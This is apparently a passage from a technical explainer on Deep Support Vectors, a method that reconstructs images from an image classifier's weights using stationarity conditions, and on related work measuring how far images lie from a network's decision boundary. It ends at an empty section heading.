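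The first is augmentation. At each step the algorithm randomly alters the candidates, for example by shifting, cropping or mirroring them, and requires the altered copies to meet the stationarity and primal conditions too. Lee and colleagues reason that a well-trained network gives the same answer for a picture and its altered copy, so a good DSV should remain one after augmentation. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place fails when the image shifts by a few pixels.

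They also use two image priors. Total variation adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6, while the same four values in the order 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 give 1.8, so the penalty favours smooth areas with few edges. The other prior penalises the overall size of the pixel values, which discourages extreme ones. The complete objective is

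DSV = arg min_x E_A [L_stat(A(x)) + β₁ L_primal(A(x)) + β₂ L_tot(x) + β₃ L_norm(x)]

where A is a random augmentation, E_A is the average over augmentations and the β's set the balance between the terms.

Neither prior contains any information about the classifier. If a DSV has smooth surfaces and clean outlines, some of that comes from the priors and would appear for any network.

### What one iteration costs

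Lee and colleagues count one forward pass and two backward passes per iteration. The forward pass computes the logits of all candidates. The first backward pass computes the weighted sum of gradients, Σ_i λ_i ∇_θ ℓ(x_i, y_i). One pass is enough because this sum is the gradient of a single number, Σ_i λ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i). The second backward pass computes how the distance D changes with each pixel.

The second pass runs through the calculation of the first, so it computes second derivatives with respect to the weights and the pixels. Lee and colleagues call their method Hessian-free, which is accurate in that the algorithm never builds a full matrix of second derivatives. Standard software computes the required product directly, using a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary pass. Their early preprint reports that a synthesis run took 15 minutes on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer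 graphics card from 2017. Those images were small, and the published version gives no corresponding time for ResNet-50.

### Using only some of the weights

Stationarity gives a separate equation for each weight, so the search can use any subset of these equations. Lee and colleagues tested this on transfer learning. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then retrained only its last layer on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and reached a training accuracy of about 80%. The search used only the last layer's equations and produced images with features of house numbers.

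The condition has a simple form in this case. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that reaches the last layer when the network processes x, and W_c the weights that turn h(x) into the logit of class c. Stationarity then becomes

W_c = Σ_i λ_i (t_ic − p_c(x_i)) h(x_i)

where t_ic is 1 if image i has label c and 0 otherwise, and p_c is the network's probability for class c. Images of class c add their features to W_c, and images of other classes subtract theirs. This is a support vector machine's stationarity condition with features in place of pixels. It constrains the features only, so any two images with the same h(x) satisfy it equally well, and the earlier layers and the image priors decide which of them the search finds.

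### The settings for ResNet-50

For the largest experiment, Lee and colleagues took a ResNet-50 from the torchvision software library, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They give these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Stationarity distance | averaged over all weights |
| Weights of the primal loss, total variation and norm penalty | 0.00002, 40 and 0.000001 |
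| Weight of the loss on augmented copies | 5 |
| Strength of translation, crop, cutout, flip and noise | 0.125, 0.2, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.01 |
| Display | 224 by 224 pixels, with increased contrast |

The appendix calls the three loss weights α, β and γ, although the objective has β₁, β₂ and β₃. The table assumes the same order. The small weight this gives the primal loss is consistent with that order, since averaging over the network's 25.6 million parameters makes the stationarity distance small too. For the CIFAR-10 images used to train new networks, the values are 0.002, 0 and 0, so those runs used augmentation without either image prior.

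For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues do not state the step sizes, the number of steps or the number of candidates per class. The number of candidates matters because a set of fewer than about 170 images has fewer pixel values than ResNet-50 has weights, so it cannot in general match all the weights exactly. They also do not report the stationarity distance at the end of a run, so it is unclear how much of the weight vector the images account for. The claim that DSVs behave like support vectors depends on this. A smaller caution is that the displayed images have higher contrast than those the optimiser produced.

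### Where the text and the pseudocode disagree

The published paper's pseudocode differs from its main text in four places. An early preprint by Lee and colleagues has a different version of the pseudocode, which helps show which differences are mistakes.

| Step | Main text | Published pseudocode | Preprint pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the weights | l1 | squared l2 | squared l2 |
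| Gradient in the sum | of the loss | of the output, times the label | of the loss |
| Primal loss once the class is right | zero | full cross-entropy | full cross-entropy |
| Update | subtracts the gradient | adds the gradient | subtracts the gradient |

The choice of distance affects which images the optimiser finds, because a few images cannot match millions of weights perfectly. If they could, the same images would bring both the l1 and squared l2 distances to zero. Suppose the sum misses 100 weights by 0.01 each and one weight by 1. The large miss makes up half of the l1 distance but 99% of the squared l2 distance, so an optimiser using squared l2 would concentrate on that weight.

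*The gradient.* The published pseudocode uses the gradient of the network's output, multiplied by the label, and keeps the plus sign that belongs to the loss gradient:

‖θ + Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(x_i; θ)‖²

This formula has the wrong sign. For a linear network with weights (1,0), no bias and one candidate x labelled +1 with a multiplier of ½, the output's gradient with respect to the weights is x. The formula therefore reaches zero at x = (−2,0), which the network assigns to class −1. With a minus sign, the solution would be (2,0), which the network correctly assigns to class +1. The labels also cause a problem when there are more than two classes, because the pseudocode uses the class number as y_i, so gradients for class 10 are weighted ten times as heavily as those for class 1.

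Even if these faults were repaired, using the output gradient would change the method. The output gradient lacks the factor 1/(1 + e^m), so a confidently classified image can contribute as easily as an uncertain one, and the procedure largely stops pushing images towards the boundary.

If the primal loss still applies cross-entropy after the network has classified a candidate correctly, it keeps increasing the candidate's margin. The search then resembles activation maximisation with an extra stationarity term, and its images would tend to lie further from the boundary than those described in the main text.

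The published pseudocode adds the gradient in its update step, which increases the loss. A program that followed it exactly would move the candidates away from the conditions they are supposed to meet.

The preprint's pseudocode matches the main text on the gradient and the update, so the published version is almost certainly wrong there. Both versions of the pseudocode differ from the main text on the distance and the primal loss, and the program may well have differed from the description on these points. The preprint also applies a square root to the gradient term to reduce outliers, a step the published paper omits. Lee and colleagues state in the conference checklist that they submitted their code as supplementary material, but the paper doesn't link to a public repository. Anyone who repeats the work from the paper alone has to choose between the versions, and should try both forms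 of the primal loss because that choice most affects where the images end up.

### Which loss makes the picture

Lee and colleagues tested what each condition contributes by generating images with the primal loss alone and with the stationarity loss alone. The primal loss alone did not produce meaningful images. The stationarity loss alone produced well-formed shapes, but according to the preprint, these often did not match the target label.

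The factor 1/(1 + e^m) would lead us to expect the mismatched labels, since a candidate contributes most when the network misclassifies it and, without the primal loss, nothing corrects the error. The failure of the primal loss is also simple to explain if the program used the rule in the main text. A small change to noise is enough to make a network assign it to another class, and the loss is zero from then on, so the image remains noise.

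This biases the comparison towards the stationarity loss. A stronger baseline would keep the cross-entropy on throughout and use the same augmentations and priors. The ablation also has no run with the priors alone and no run without the augmentations, and it reports only example images, with no scores. It supports the claim that stationarity adds visible structure, but it can't show how much of the structure in a finished DSV comes from the weights.

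### The comparison with guided diffusion

Diffusion models, which are behind many current image generators, also turn noise into pictures step by step. They learn the score, ∇_x log p(x), which is the direction in which a small change makes an image more probable as a member of the training data. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier steers the process towards a class y:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε_t (∇_x log p(x_t) + γ ∇_x log p(y|x_t))

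Lee and colleagues write their own update in the same form:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η ([∇_x L_stat + β₂ ∇_x L_tot + β₃ ∇_x L_norm] + β₁ ∇_x L_primal)

*Deep Support Vectors* identifies the bracketed terms with the score and the primal term with guidance. As evidence, it cites the ablation, in which images generated without the bracketed terms have no structure.

Minimising the primal loss is almost the same as applying guidance. The cross-entropy is minus log p(y|x), so its negative gradient is the guidance term. The only difference is that the primal loss is zero once the network assigns the image to the target class, while guidance continues.

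The match with the score is much looser. A score belongs to a probability distribution, and Lee and colleagues do not identify a distribution whose score would be the bracketed terms. A score also depends on one image at a time, whereas a candidate's stationarity gradient depends on its own multiplier and on all the other candidates, because they share one sum. If the rest of the set already accounts for the weights, the condition gives no direction to a new image. Diffusion models also learn a separate score for each noise level, and they generate images roughly as often as similar ones occur in the data. The DSV search uses a single objective and stops near a minimum, and there is no reason to expect its images to occur at the right frequencies.

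In the preprint, Lee and colleagues described the target as the edge of the data manifold rather than the whole of it, which implies that the two procedures sample different things. The analogy has one practical use. If the label acts as guidance, one can change it and see how the image changes, which Lee and colleagues did in two ways.

### Mixing two labels

A soft label divides the target between classes. Lee and colleagues used y = (1 − δ)y_a + δy_b with δ = 0.6, so class a gets 0.4 and class b gets 0.6. They show four pairs from ImageNet: balloon and spaniel, shield and dumbbell, harp and lobster, and Scottish dog and sink. The balloon and spaniel image contains both objects, while the harp and lobster image shows a harp made of lobster claws. Changing δ gradually gives a series of images that moves smoothly from one class to the other.

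The formula explains why such images lie between the classes. The cross-entropy for the soft label is

−0.4 log p_a − 0.6 log p_b

The cross-entropy is smallest, at 0.67, when the network's probabilities are exactly 0.4 for class a and 0.6 for class b. The logit of class b then exceeds that of class a by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. An ordinary label sets no such target because its cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows. Optimising with a soft label therefore directly targets an image close to the decision boundary between two chosen classes, and δ = 0.5 would target one exactly on it.

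Soft labels do not fit well with the rest of the method. The primal loss is zero once the network chooses the correct class, but a soft label has no single correct class. If the class with the larger share, b, counted as correct, the loss would fall to zero as soon as the network chose b, whatever probability it gave class a. Soft labels therefore seem to need a cross-entropy loss that is always applied, as in the pseudocode.

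The stationarity loss has the opposite problem. With a soft label whose shares are t_c, each image contributes

λ Σ_c (t_c − p_c) ∇_θ z_c

to the sum, where z_c is the logit of class c. This is zero when the probabilities equal the shares, so an image that matches its soft label perfectly does not help to account for the weights. The theory gives no reason to expect such images either, because it concerns the images and labels that the network trained on, and a ResNet-50 with the usual ImageNet training receives one class per picture.

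Lee and colleagues conclude that a classifier can learn the semantics of a dataset even though it is trained only to name classes. The lobster harp is striking, since an image with the two objects side by side would also satisfy the loss. But they do not report how often a pair fuses, how often both objects appear separately, and how often the search fails.

### Editing a picture by changing its label

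The search can also start from an existing picture. Lee and colleagues give the picture a new target label and run the same optimisation. In their main example, they label a photograph of a yacht "scarf", and the sail turns into a scarf while the rest of the scene keeps its layout. In another test, they used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and starting pictures from CIFAR-100. These pictures could show something outside the classifier's ten classes, such as a flower, while the target was one of the ten, such as "deer".

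The objective has no term that keeps the image close to the original. The layout survives because the search starts from the original, makes small changes and stops once the conditions hold approximately. Adversarial examples also change a picture slightly so that a classifier assigns it a different class, but a person hardly notices the change. The edits here are visible because the image must also satisfy the stationarity loss and the priors, and because the network must still assign it the new class after random shifts and crops.

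Some diffusion models can edit pictures from a written instruction without a mask, so Lee and colleagues go too far when they write that other methods cannot make such edits and that a diffusion model would need a mask to mark the region to change. Their method is unusual because it uses only a classifier, which nobody trained to produce images. An edit also has an advantage as evidence over an image synthesised from noise, because one can compare it with the real starting picture and see which changes the new label brought.

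### Training a generator on the same condition

Pixel optimisation has to start again for every new image. A year before the DSV paper, Yu and Wang's *Generator Born from Classifier* (2023) used the stationarity condition to train a second network, which turns random noise and a label into an image in a single forward pass.

Yu and Wang keep much closer to the theory. They use an extension of the maximum-margin theorem to quasi-homogeneous networks, in which different weights may scale by different powers. For example, doubling the weights and first-layer biases of a two-layer network and quadrupling its output biases makes every score exactly four times as large. The extended theorem covers networks with biases, skip connections and normalisation layers, but only the weights with the largest power must equal the weighted sum of gradients (up to a scaling factor). For all other weights, the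 sum must be zero. Yu and Wang find the powers by solving linear equations, one for each random input fed to the network.

The stationarity loss in Deep Support Vectors divides both sides of the condition by the number of training images, which turns the sum into an average that a batch of generated images can estimate. The multipliers come from another small network, which takes an image and its label. It ends in a ReLU, so no multiplier can be negative and no image has to be deleted.

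The main difference from the DSV method is the second loss. Yu and Wang enforce complementary slackness together with primal feasibility. If m is an image's margin and s is the smallest margin in the training set, the loss for that image is

max(m − s − δ, 0) + max(s − m, 0)

Here δ is a small tolerance. The loss is zero for margins between s and s + δ and rises on both sides of that range. With s = 2 and δ = 0.1, an image with a margin of 1 has a loss of 1, one with a margin of 2.05 has a loss of 0, and one with a margin of 5 has a loss of 2.9. The primal loss of Lee and colleagues would be zero for all three.

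Since s is unknown, Yu and Wang let the optimiser adjust it along with everything else. This is a practical but partial solution to the problem that Haim and colleagues avoided by dropping the condition. With s free, the U-shaped loss pushes all generated images towards about the same margin, and only the stationarity loss can help determine which margin is right.

Yu and Wang first tested the idea on 18 points on a circle, in three classes. The classifier's regions extended far beyond the points, but the generated points gathered around the real ones, with some noise. For images, they trained three-layer, fully connected classifiers with batch normalisation on 500 digits from MNIST and on sets of 100 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Each face classifier learned one yes-or-no attribute, such as an open mouth or pale skin. They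 used all the training images at every step until the loss converged, to approach the limit that the theorem describes.

The generator had three fully connected and three convolutional layers and trained for 50,000 epochs with a total variation penalty. It produced recognisable digits and faces, which Yu and Wang display next to the most similar training images. They also trained a single generator on two classifiers, one for digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9, and it could produce all ten digits.

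Yu and Wang hope that the generator will discover the original distribution of the data, but the conditions concern only images on the margin, and the U-shaped loss penalises any generated image that the classifier finds easier than those. With 50 images per class, a large share of the training set may be on the margin, so the margin images may differ little from the full data, but the difference could be large with a million photographs. The generator's convolutional layers also favour natural-looking images, as the untrained network did in Elbaz and colleagues' experiments, so part of the picture quality may come from the generator's structure. Yu and Wang did not test the method on a classifier of ResNet-50's size.

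## How near the boundary the synthesised images are

Yu and Wang's generator has a loss term that keeps the margin of every generated image within a narrow range. The DSV search has no such term because Lee and colleagues leave out complementary slackness, the only condition that would require an image to have a particular margin. A DSV can therefore end up near the decision boundary only as a side effect of the other losses.

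### The entropy evidence

Lee and colleagues report that the entropy of the candidate images rises during the search, and they take this as a hint that the finished images lie close to the boundary. In the introduction, they also claim that training images selected by the method are closer to the boundary than other training images, and they cite entropy values as evidence. The experiments section describes only the rise over time, not how the final values compare with those of ordinary photographs.

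The same rise in entropy could occur without the stationarity condition. Suppose the network classifies a candidate's starting noise as a frog with 99% confidence, and the target label is "deer". To change the answer, the search must move the candidate across a boundary, where the network is less certain, so the entropy goes up. Any search that changes a confident answer would have this effect.

An image can also have high entropy and a clear top class, as the comparison of the cat picture with two tied logits showed. Even the exact probabilities don't determine the distance to the boundary. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) derives bounds on this distance for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The distance is between features, the 768 numbers that the network computes from each image. Under these bounds,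 an image whose top probability is 60% can be 0.42 to 3 units from the boundary, and one at 90% can be 2.27 to 5.07 units away, so the less confident image may be farther from the boundary. The nearest rival class may also not be the one with the second-highest probability.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) makes the simpler assumption that the largest logit is proportional to an image's distance from the boundary. It uses the logit because softmax probabilities saturate away from the boundary and so lose information about how easy an image is. The assumption can't hold exactly, because adding 5 to every logit raises the largest one without moving the boundary.

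### What the multipliers allow

Whether the DeepKKT conditions themselves force an image to be near the boundary depends partly on how large its multiplier can be. With two classes, the loss gradient is the output gradient scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If their output gradients are equally long, an image at p = 0.99 needs a multiplier 50 times as large as an image on the boundary to contribute as much to the stationarity sum.

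A larger multiplier can compensate for a confident image's small loss gradient, since the conditions require only that multipliers are not negative. Any set of images that satisfies stationarity with output gradients and multipliers μ_i also satisfies it with loss gradients and multipliers λ_i = μ_i/(1 − p_i). Using the loss gradient therefore changes the path of the search but not the set of exact solutions. In the weight-decay formula of Buzaglo and colleagues, by contrast, all images share one multiplier, so nothing compensates for a confident image's small gradient.

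The path still matters because a search stops after a limited number of steps. The factor 1 − p also scales the gradient that updates the multiplier, so at p = 0.99 the multiplier grows 50 times more slowly than at p = 0.5 and has to grow 50 times as much. With plain gradient steps and other things equal, that takes about 2,500 times as long. An optimiser that rescales its steps, as many do, would reduce the difference. In practice the search probably favours uncertain images, but how strongly depends on the step sizes and the starting multipliers.

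### What the length of the weight vector fixes

Homogeneous networks allow a more exact calculation. By definition, Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity:

θ · ∇_θ Φ(θ; x) = L Φ(θ; x)

Now take the stationarity condition with output gradients, θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i), and form the dot product of both sides with θ:

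‖θ‖² = L Σ_i λ_i y_i Φ(θ; x_i)

Each term of the sum is a multiplier times a margin. The length of the weight vector determines the sum but not the individual margins.

The two-weight network a·ReLU(b·x) shows how much freedom stationarity leaves in an input's distance from the boundary. If both weights are 3, then ‖θ‖² = 18 and L = 2, so the sum of each multiplier times its margin must be 9. An input of 4 has a margin of 36 and meets this condition with a multiplier of ¼. An input of 0.01 has a margin of 0.09 and meets it with a multiplier of 100. Both inputs satisfy stationarity, although one is 400 times as far from the boundary as the other. Complementary slackness would remove this freedom by requiring every image with a positive multiplier to have the same margin.

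The identity rules out a set of images that all lie exactly on the boundary. Their margins would all be zero, so the sum would be zero too, and the set could not account for the weights of a homogeneous two-class network.

With loss gradients, an image contributes λ(1 − p)m, where m is its margin. For a fixed multiplier λ, this is zero on the boundary, peaks at 0.28λ at a margin of about 1.28 (where p is 0.78), and falls to 0.03λ at a margin of 5. An image on the wrong side contributes a negative amount, however large its gradient is. The stationarity condition therefore somewhat favours images on the correct side here, which partly counteracts the tendency of the search to move images across the boundary, where gradients are larger. A margin of 1.28 would still be small in a network whose training images have margins of 10 or more.

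With more than two classes, the margin gives way to the correct logit minus the average of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities:

‖θ‖² = L Σ_i λ_i [z_y(x_i) − Σ_c p_c(x_i) z_c(x_i)]

An image on the boundary can now contribute. With logits of 2, 2 and 0, the bracket is 0.13, compared with 0.42 for logits of 2, 1 and 0. The bracket can also be positive for an image the network narrowly misclassifies, so a set of images can satisfy stationarity even if some of its labels are wrong.

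ResNet-50 is not homogeneous, so the identity does not hold exactly for it. This does not help locate the images, because it only removes a known relation between scores and weights.

Augmentation adds a push away from the boundary, because the primal loss also applies to shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of each candidate. If a candidate is so close to the boundary that a small shift changes its class, some copies incur a loss, and the search moves the candidate further into its own region. How far it moves depends on how much the margin varies between copies and on the weight of the primal loss, which is very small in the ImageNet settings.

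### How close ordinary photographs are

If someone measured the DSVs and found them close to the boundary, we could interpret the result only if we knew how close ordinary photographs are.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the boundary around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that makes the network give a wrong answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. An exact search is infeasible, so the boundary may be closer than the distances they found. To locate the boundary between these directions, they also drew random mixtures of them and ran a binary search along each.

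They compared networks given ordinary training with networks given adversarial training, in which the training set also includes images altered to cause errors. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks after a change of a given length to the images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every colour value by 1/255 gives a length of 0.22.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, closest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, closest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
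|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

With ordinary training, a change of about one brightness step per colour value makes the network misclassify nearly every image, and most images have at least ten independent directions in which a change this small is enough. The distance to the boundary grows slowly as directions are added, with most of the growth in the first few. People could see the changes only beyond the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, and at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

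Fifty directions are a small part of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and random noise of the same length rarely changes a network's answer. The distances to the boundary along random mixtures of the 50 directions may also be somewhat too small, because Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. For the ordinary network, these could be as few as 40% of the mixtures. Neither caveat affects the distances along the 50 directions themselves.

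They also measured how the boundary curves, using 50 images and networks with a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU, since curvature requires second derivatives. At every boundary point, the surface curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary curved more between an image and its nearest misclassified neighbour than between two test images, and more in the directions found by the search than in random ones. In the ordinary networks it curved away from the image on average. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the image, and the type of training mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy. Curvature matters for measuring DSVs because dividing the margin by the slope gives the exact distance only if the boundary is flat.

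The classes on the other side of the boundary depended on training too. Paiton and colleagues counted which wrong classes appeared within the 50 directions and computed the entropy of the counts. For deer, adversarial training raised the entropy from 1.41 to 1.98, so the wrong answers were spread more evenly over the other classes. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50, but for only six in a larger network. They conclude that after adversarial training the nearest classes depend less on similarity of meaning. The changes to the images became more meaningful, however. For example, pictures of boats that the adversarially trained network classified as cars had gained something like wheels.

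A photograph of a ship, altered by about one brightness step per colour value, lies on the boundary of an ordinary network and still looks like a ship. Closeness to the boundary cannot explain any antlers in a DSV labelled "deer", since many images without antlers are equally close. The antlers must come from the stationarity condition, the label, the image priors or some combination of them.

### Whether training moves the boundary away

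Training a support vector machine places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. To check whether ordinary networks behave this way, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the average distance from training and test images to the boundary after every epoch, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. The distance jumped after the first epoch and then shrank, even while the test error was still falling. Adversarial training greatly slowed this decline. The distances for training and test images did not differ significantly, but wrongly classified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

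The measured fall in distance to the boundary during training is compatible with the theory of Lyu and Li, in which the margin, relative to the length of the weights, tends to grow. They note that this relative margin, divided by a constant that limits how fast the network's output can change, is a lower bound on the distance, and a lower bound can rise while the distance falls. Lyu and Li also found that images moved further from the boundary when they continued training to extremely small losses, which few practical networks reach.

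The similarity between training and test images is also relevant to the membership attack of Golbari and colleagues, who found that the images with the smallest margins were mostly ones the network had never trained on. They measured margins as differences between logits, whereas Mickisch and colleagues averaged distances between pictures, and the two groups used different networks. A DSV could therefore look unusual by one measure and ordinary by the other.

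### Is almost everything near the boundary?

Lee and colleagues address why one should sample near the boundary rather than far from it. They argue that most data points lie close to the boundary anyway, because data are scarce in a high-dimensional space, so every sample matters and would serve as a DSV.

The measurements support the first half of this reply, at least for networks with ordinary training, but not the reason given for it. The short changes that Paiton and colleagues found are mostly invisible patterns, which have little to do with how photographs differ from one another. If a deer photograph is close to the boundary in such a direction, that does not mean that it resembles a horse or that the training set has few deer.

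An image can be close to the boundary without having affected the network's weights. A support vector affects them because it is on the margin and has a positive multiplier, whatever its distance from the boundary in pixels. Mickisch and colleagues found that test images, which the network never trained on, were just as close to the boundary as training images. However, Buzaglo and colleagues found most training images on or near the margin in a network trained on 5,000 pictures. The link between closeness and influence may therefore hold for small datasets, but nobody has shown it for a ResNet-50 trained on more than a million images.

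The reply also weakens the original claim. Support vectors explain a linear machine because they are few, but if nearly all photographs are near the boundary, being near it doesn't distinguish a DSV from any other image.

### Measuring the distance directly

Two quantities would show how near the boundary the DSVs are, but Lee and colleagues report neither. The easier one to compute is the gap between the two highest logits, which takes a single forward pass per image and equals the margin when the image is correctly classified. The other is the length of the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class.

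Mickisch and colleagues estimated the distance from an image to the decision boundary using DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the network as linear around the current image. For each rival class, DeepFool approximates the distance to that class's boundary by dividing the difference in scores by the length of the gradient of that difference. It then moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries and repeats the calculation until the class changes. The total displacement is an upper bound on the distance, since a shorter route may exist.

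The logit gap can replace this calculation only if it ranks images in the same order. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested this on 32 adversarially trained networks, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In 30 of the networks, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.68 to 0.85, which means the two measures agreed on which image was closer to the boundary for roughly 84% to 93% of all pairs. In the other two, it was 0.28 and 0.43. At 0.28, they agreed on only 64% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

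These figures do not transfer directly to DSVs. Lee and colleagues used a ResNet-50 without adversarial training, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially constructed inputs to future research. A DSV is such an input, so both quantities need measuring.

Each DSV's logit gap and distance to the boundary should be compared with those of training and test photographs of the same class, in the same network and with the same preprocessing. The DSVs should be the images that the optimiser produced, without the contrast added to the published pictures. It would also help to include images made with the primal loss and the priors but no stationarity loss, because any difference between those and the DSVs would be due to the weights. The claim that DSVs behave like points on the margin would have some support if their logit gaps were much smaller than those of most training photographs, but none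 if their gaps and distances fell within the ordinary range for photographs.

The smallest change that moves an image across the boundary is usually an invisible pattern, so its size may not be the most informative measure of distance. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) adapts DeepFool to move only along the principal components of the data, the directions in which real images vary most. For a DSV labelled "deer", this would measure how much the picture must change in those directions before the network calls it something else.

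## Searching for the boundary without the weight condition

Unlike the DSV search, some methods look for the decision boundary directly, without a condition on the weights. They need only the network's outputs and its input gradients. An input gradient lists, for each pixel, how much a score would change if that pixel's value increased slightly, whereas the gradients in the stationarity condition measure the effect of changing the weights.

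### The smallest change to a real picture

Finding the smallest change that turns a photograph into an adversarial example is the same problem as finding the nearest point of the boundary. If x is the photograph, y its correct class and δ the change, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to max_{c≠y} z_c(x + δ) > z_y(x + δ)

For a linear classifier, the step to the boundary can be computed exactly as δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖². In the earlier example with f(x) = x₁ − 1, the training point (4,1) has a score of 3, so δ is (−3,0) and the point moves to (1,1), which is on the boundary.

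Finding the decision boundary of a deep network requires a search. Paiton and colleagues minimise 1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖, where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. The first term falls as the network assigns less probability to the correct class, and the second penalises large changes δ to the input x. They use a binary search to set κ, which balances the two terms. They also require that a wrong class scores highest, because otherwise the search could settle on an input where all classes tie.

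The change can be tiny because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a linear score has a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 on each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. If every value moves one brightness step in the direction that increases the score, the score rises by about 1.2. Steps of the same size in random directions typically change it by only 0.02, which is why random noise rarely changes the answer.

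For an ordinary network, the nearest boundary image looks just like the original photograph, so a viewer cannot see from it what the network has learned. The length of δ and the winning class are still useful measurements. One can magnify δ and display it separately, but it usually looks like noise.

### Points with equal scores

An adversarial example lies slightly beyond the boundary, where a wrong class already has the highest score. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamid Karimi, Tyler Derr and Jiliang Tang propose DeepDIG, which looks for images on the boundary itself, where two chosen classes, s and t, have equal scores.

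DeepDIG begins by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder A₁ receives training pictures of class s and minimises

‖x − A₁(x)‖² + α·CE(f(A₁(x)), t)

where CE is the cross-entropy with t as the target class. The first term keeps the rebuilt picture close to the original, and the second makes the classifier assign it to t. Karimi and colleagues chose α = 0.8 by checking how often the classifier changed its answer and whether the pictures still looked real. They then train another autoencoder on these outputs, with s as the target, to bring them back across the boundary. This gives two near copies of each original, one on each side.

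The last stage is a binary search along the straight line between the two copies. The algorithm classifies the midpoint, which then replaces the copy in the same class, so the segment halves each time. The search stops when the probabilities of s and t differ by less than 0.0001. If both are close to 0.5, their logits differ by about 0.0002 at most. The search fails if a midpoint falls in a third class, so when it succeeds, s and t tie for the highest probability.

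Karimi and colleagues tested two networks on each of three datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For comparison, they ran the binary search directly between real pictures from the two classes, paired either at random or by the similarity of their features inside the network. The table shows how often each method found a boundary image.

| Dataset and classes | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Similar pairs |
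|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 2 | 98.7–99.2% | 48.5–79.3% | 22.5–86.5% |
| FashionMNIST, trousers and pullover | 93.2–98.9% | 16.0–30.6% | 8.4–33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, car and bird | 70.6–73.7% | 12.1–14.0% | 13.6–38.5% |

A long line between two unrelated pictures often passes through the region of a third class. DeepDIG avoids this by keeping the ends of the line close together. Pairing real pictures also produces overlays, such as trousers on top of a pullover. DeepDIG's images look like ordinary members of the starting class, although its CIFAR-10 images lose their colours.

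This realism limits what a viewer can learn. An image on the boundary between 1 and 2 looks like a normal example of whichever digit the method started from, so it doesn't show which feature the network uses to tell the two digits apart.

DeepDIG images are more useful for measuring the boundary. Karimi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on the features that each network computes before its last layer. It separated ordinary test pictures of the two classes with over 99% accuracy, but its accuracy on the boundary images was between 37% and 83%. They also counted how often the predicted class changes along a straight line between two boundary images. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, it changed about twice as often in the convolutional networks as in the fully connected ones. They tested only one network of each kind per dataset, so the difference might not hold for other networks.

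### Letting an image generator restrict the search

A visual counterfactual is an edited picture that changes the classifier's answer through a difference people can see, such as an added smile. To get such edits, most methods search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. If G(c) is the picture that a generator makes from a list of numbers c, a simple version of the objective is

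CE(f(G(c)), t) + μ·distance(G(c), x)

The search changes c instead of the pixels. Most invisible pixel patterns drop out because the generator cannot produce them.

Many earlier methods used GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. *Looking in the mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treats the decision boundary in the classifier's feature space as a mirror and shows the whole transition from the original picture to the counterfactual. If the boundary is flat in that space, the point halfway between a picture's features and their reflection has equal scores for the two classes.

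Most recent methods add noise to a photograph and let a diffusion model remove it step by step, guided by the classifier. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) allows changes only around the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest classifier gradients. It measures realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of edited and real pictures; lower is better. When adding smiles to faces, its FID was 0.71, compared with 15.94 for a version that could edit the whole picture. Both versions changed the classifier's answer every time.

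The approach also works on images other than faces. In driving scenes, which the classifier labels as "go forward" or "slow down", the edits changed the colours of traffic lights. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as sorrel horse and zebra, at least 99.7% of the edits succeeded.

### FiRe step by step

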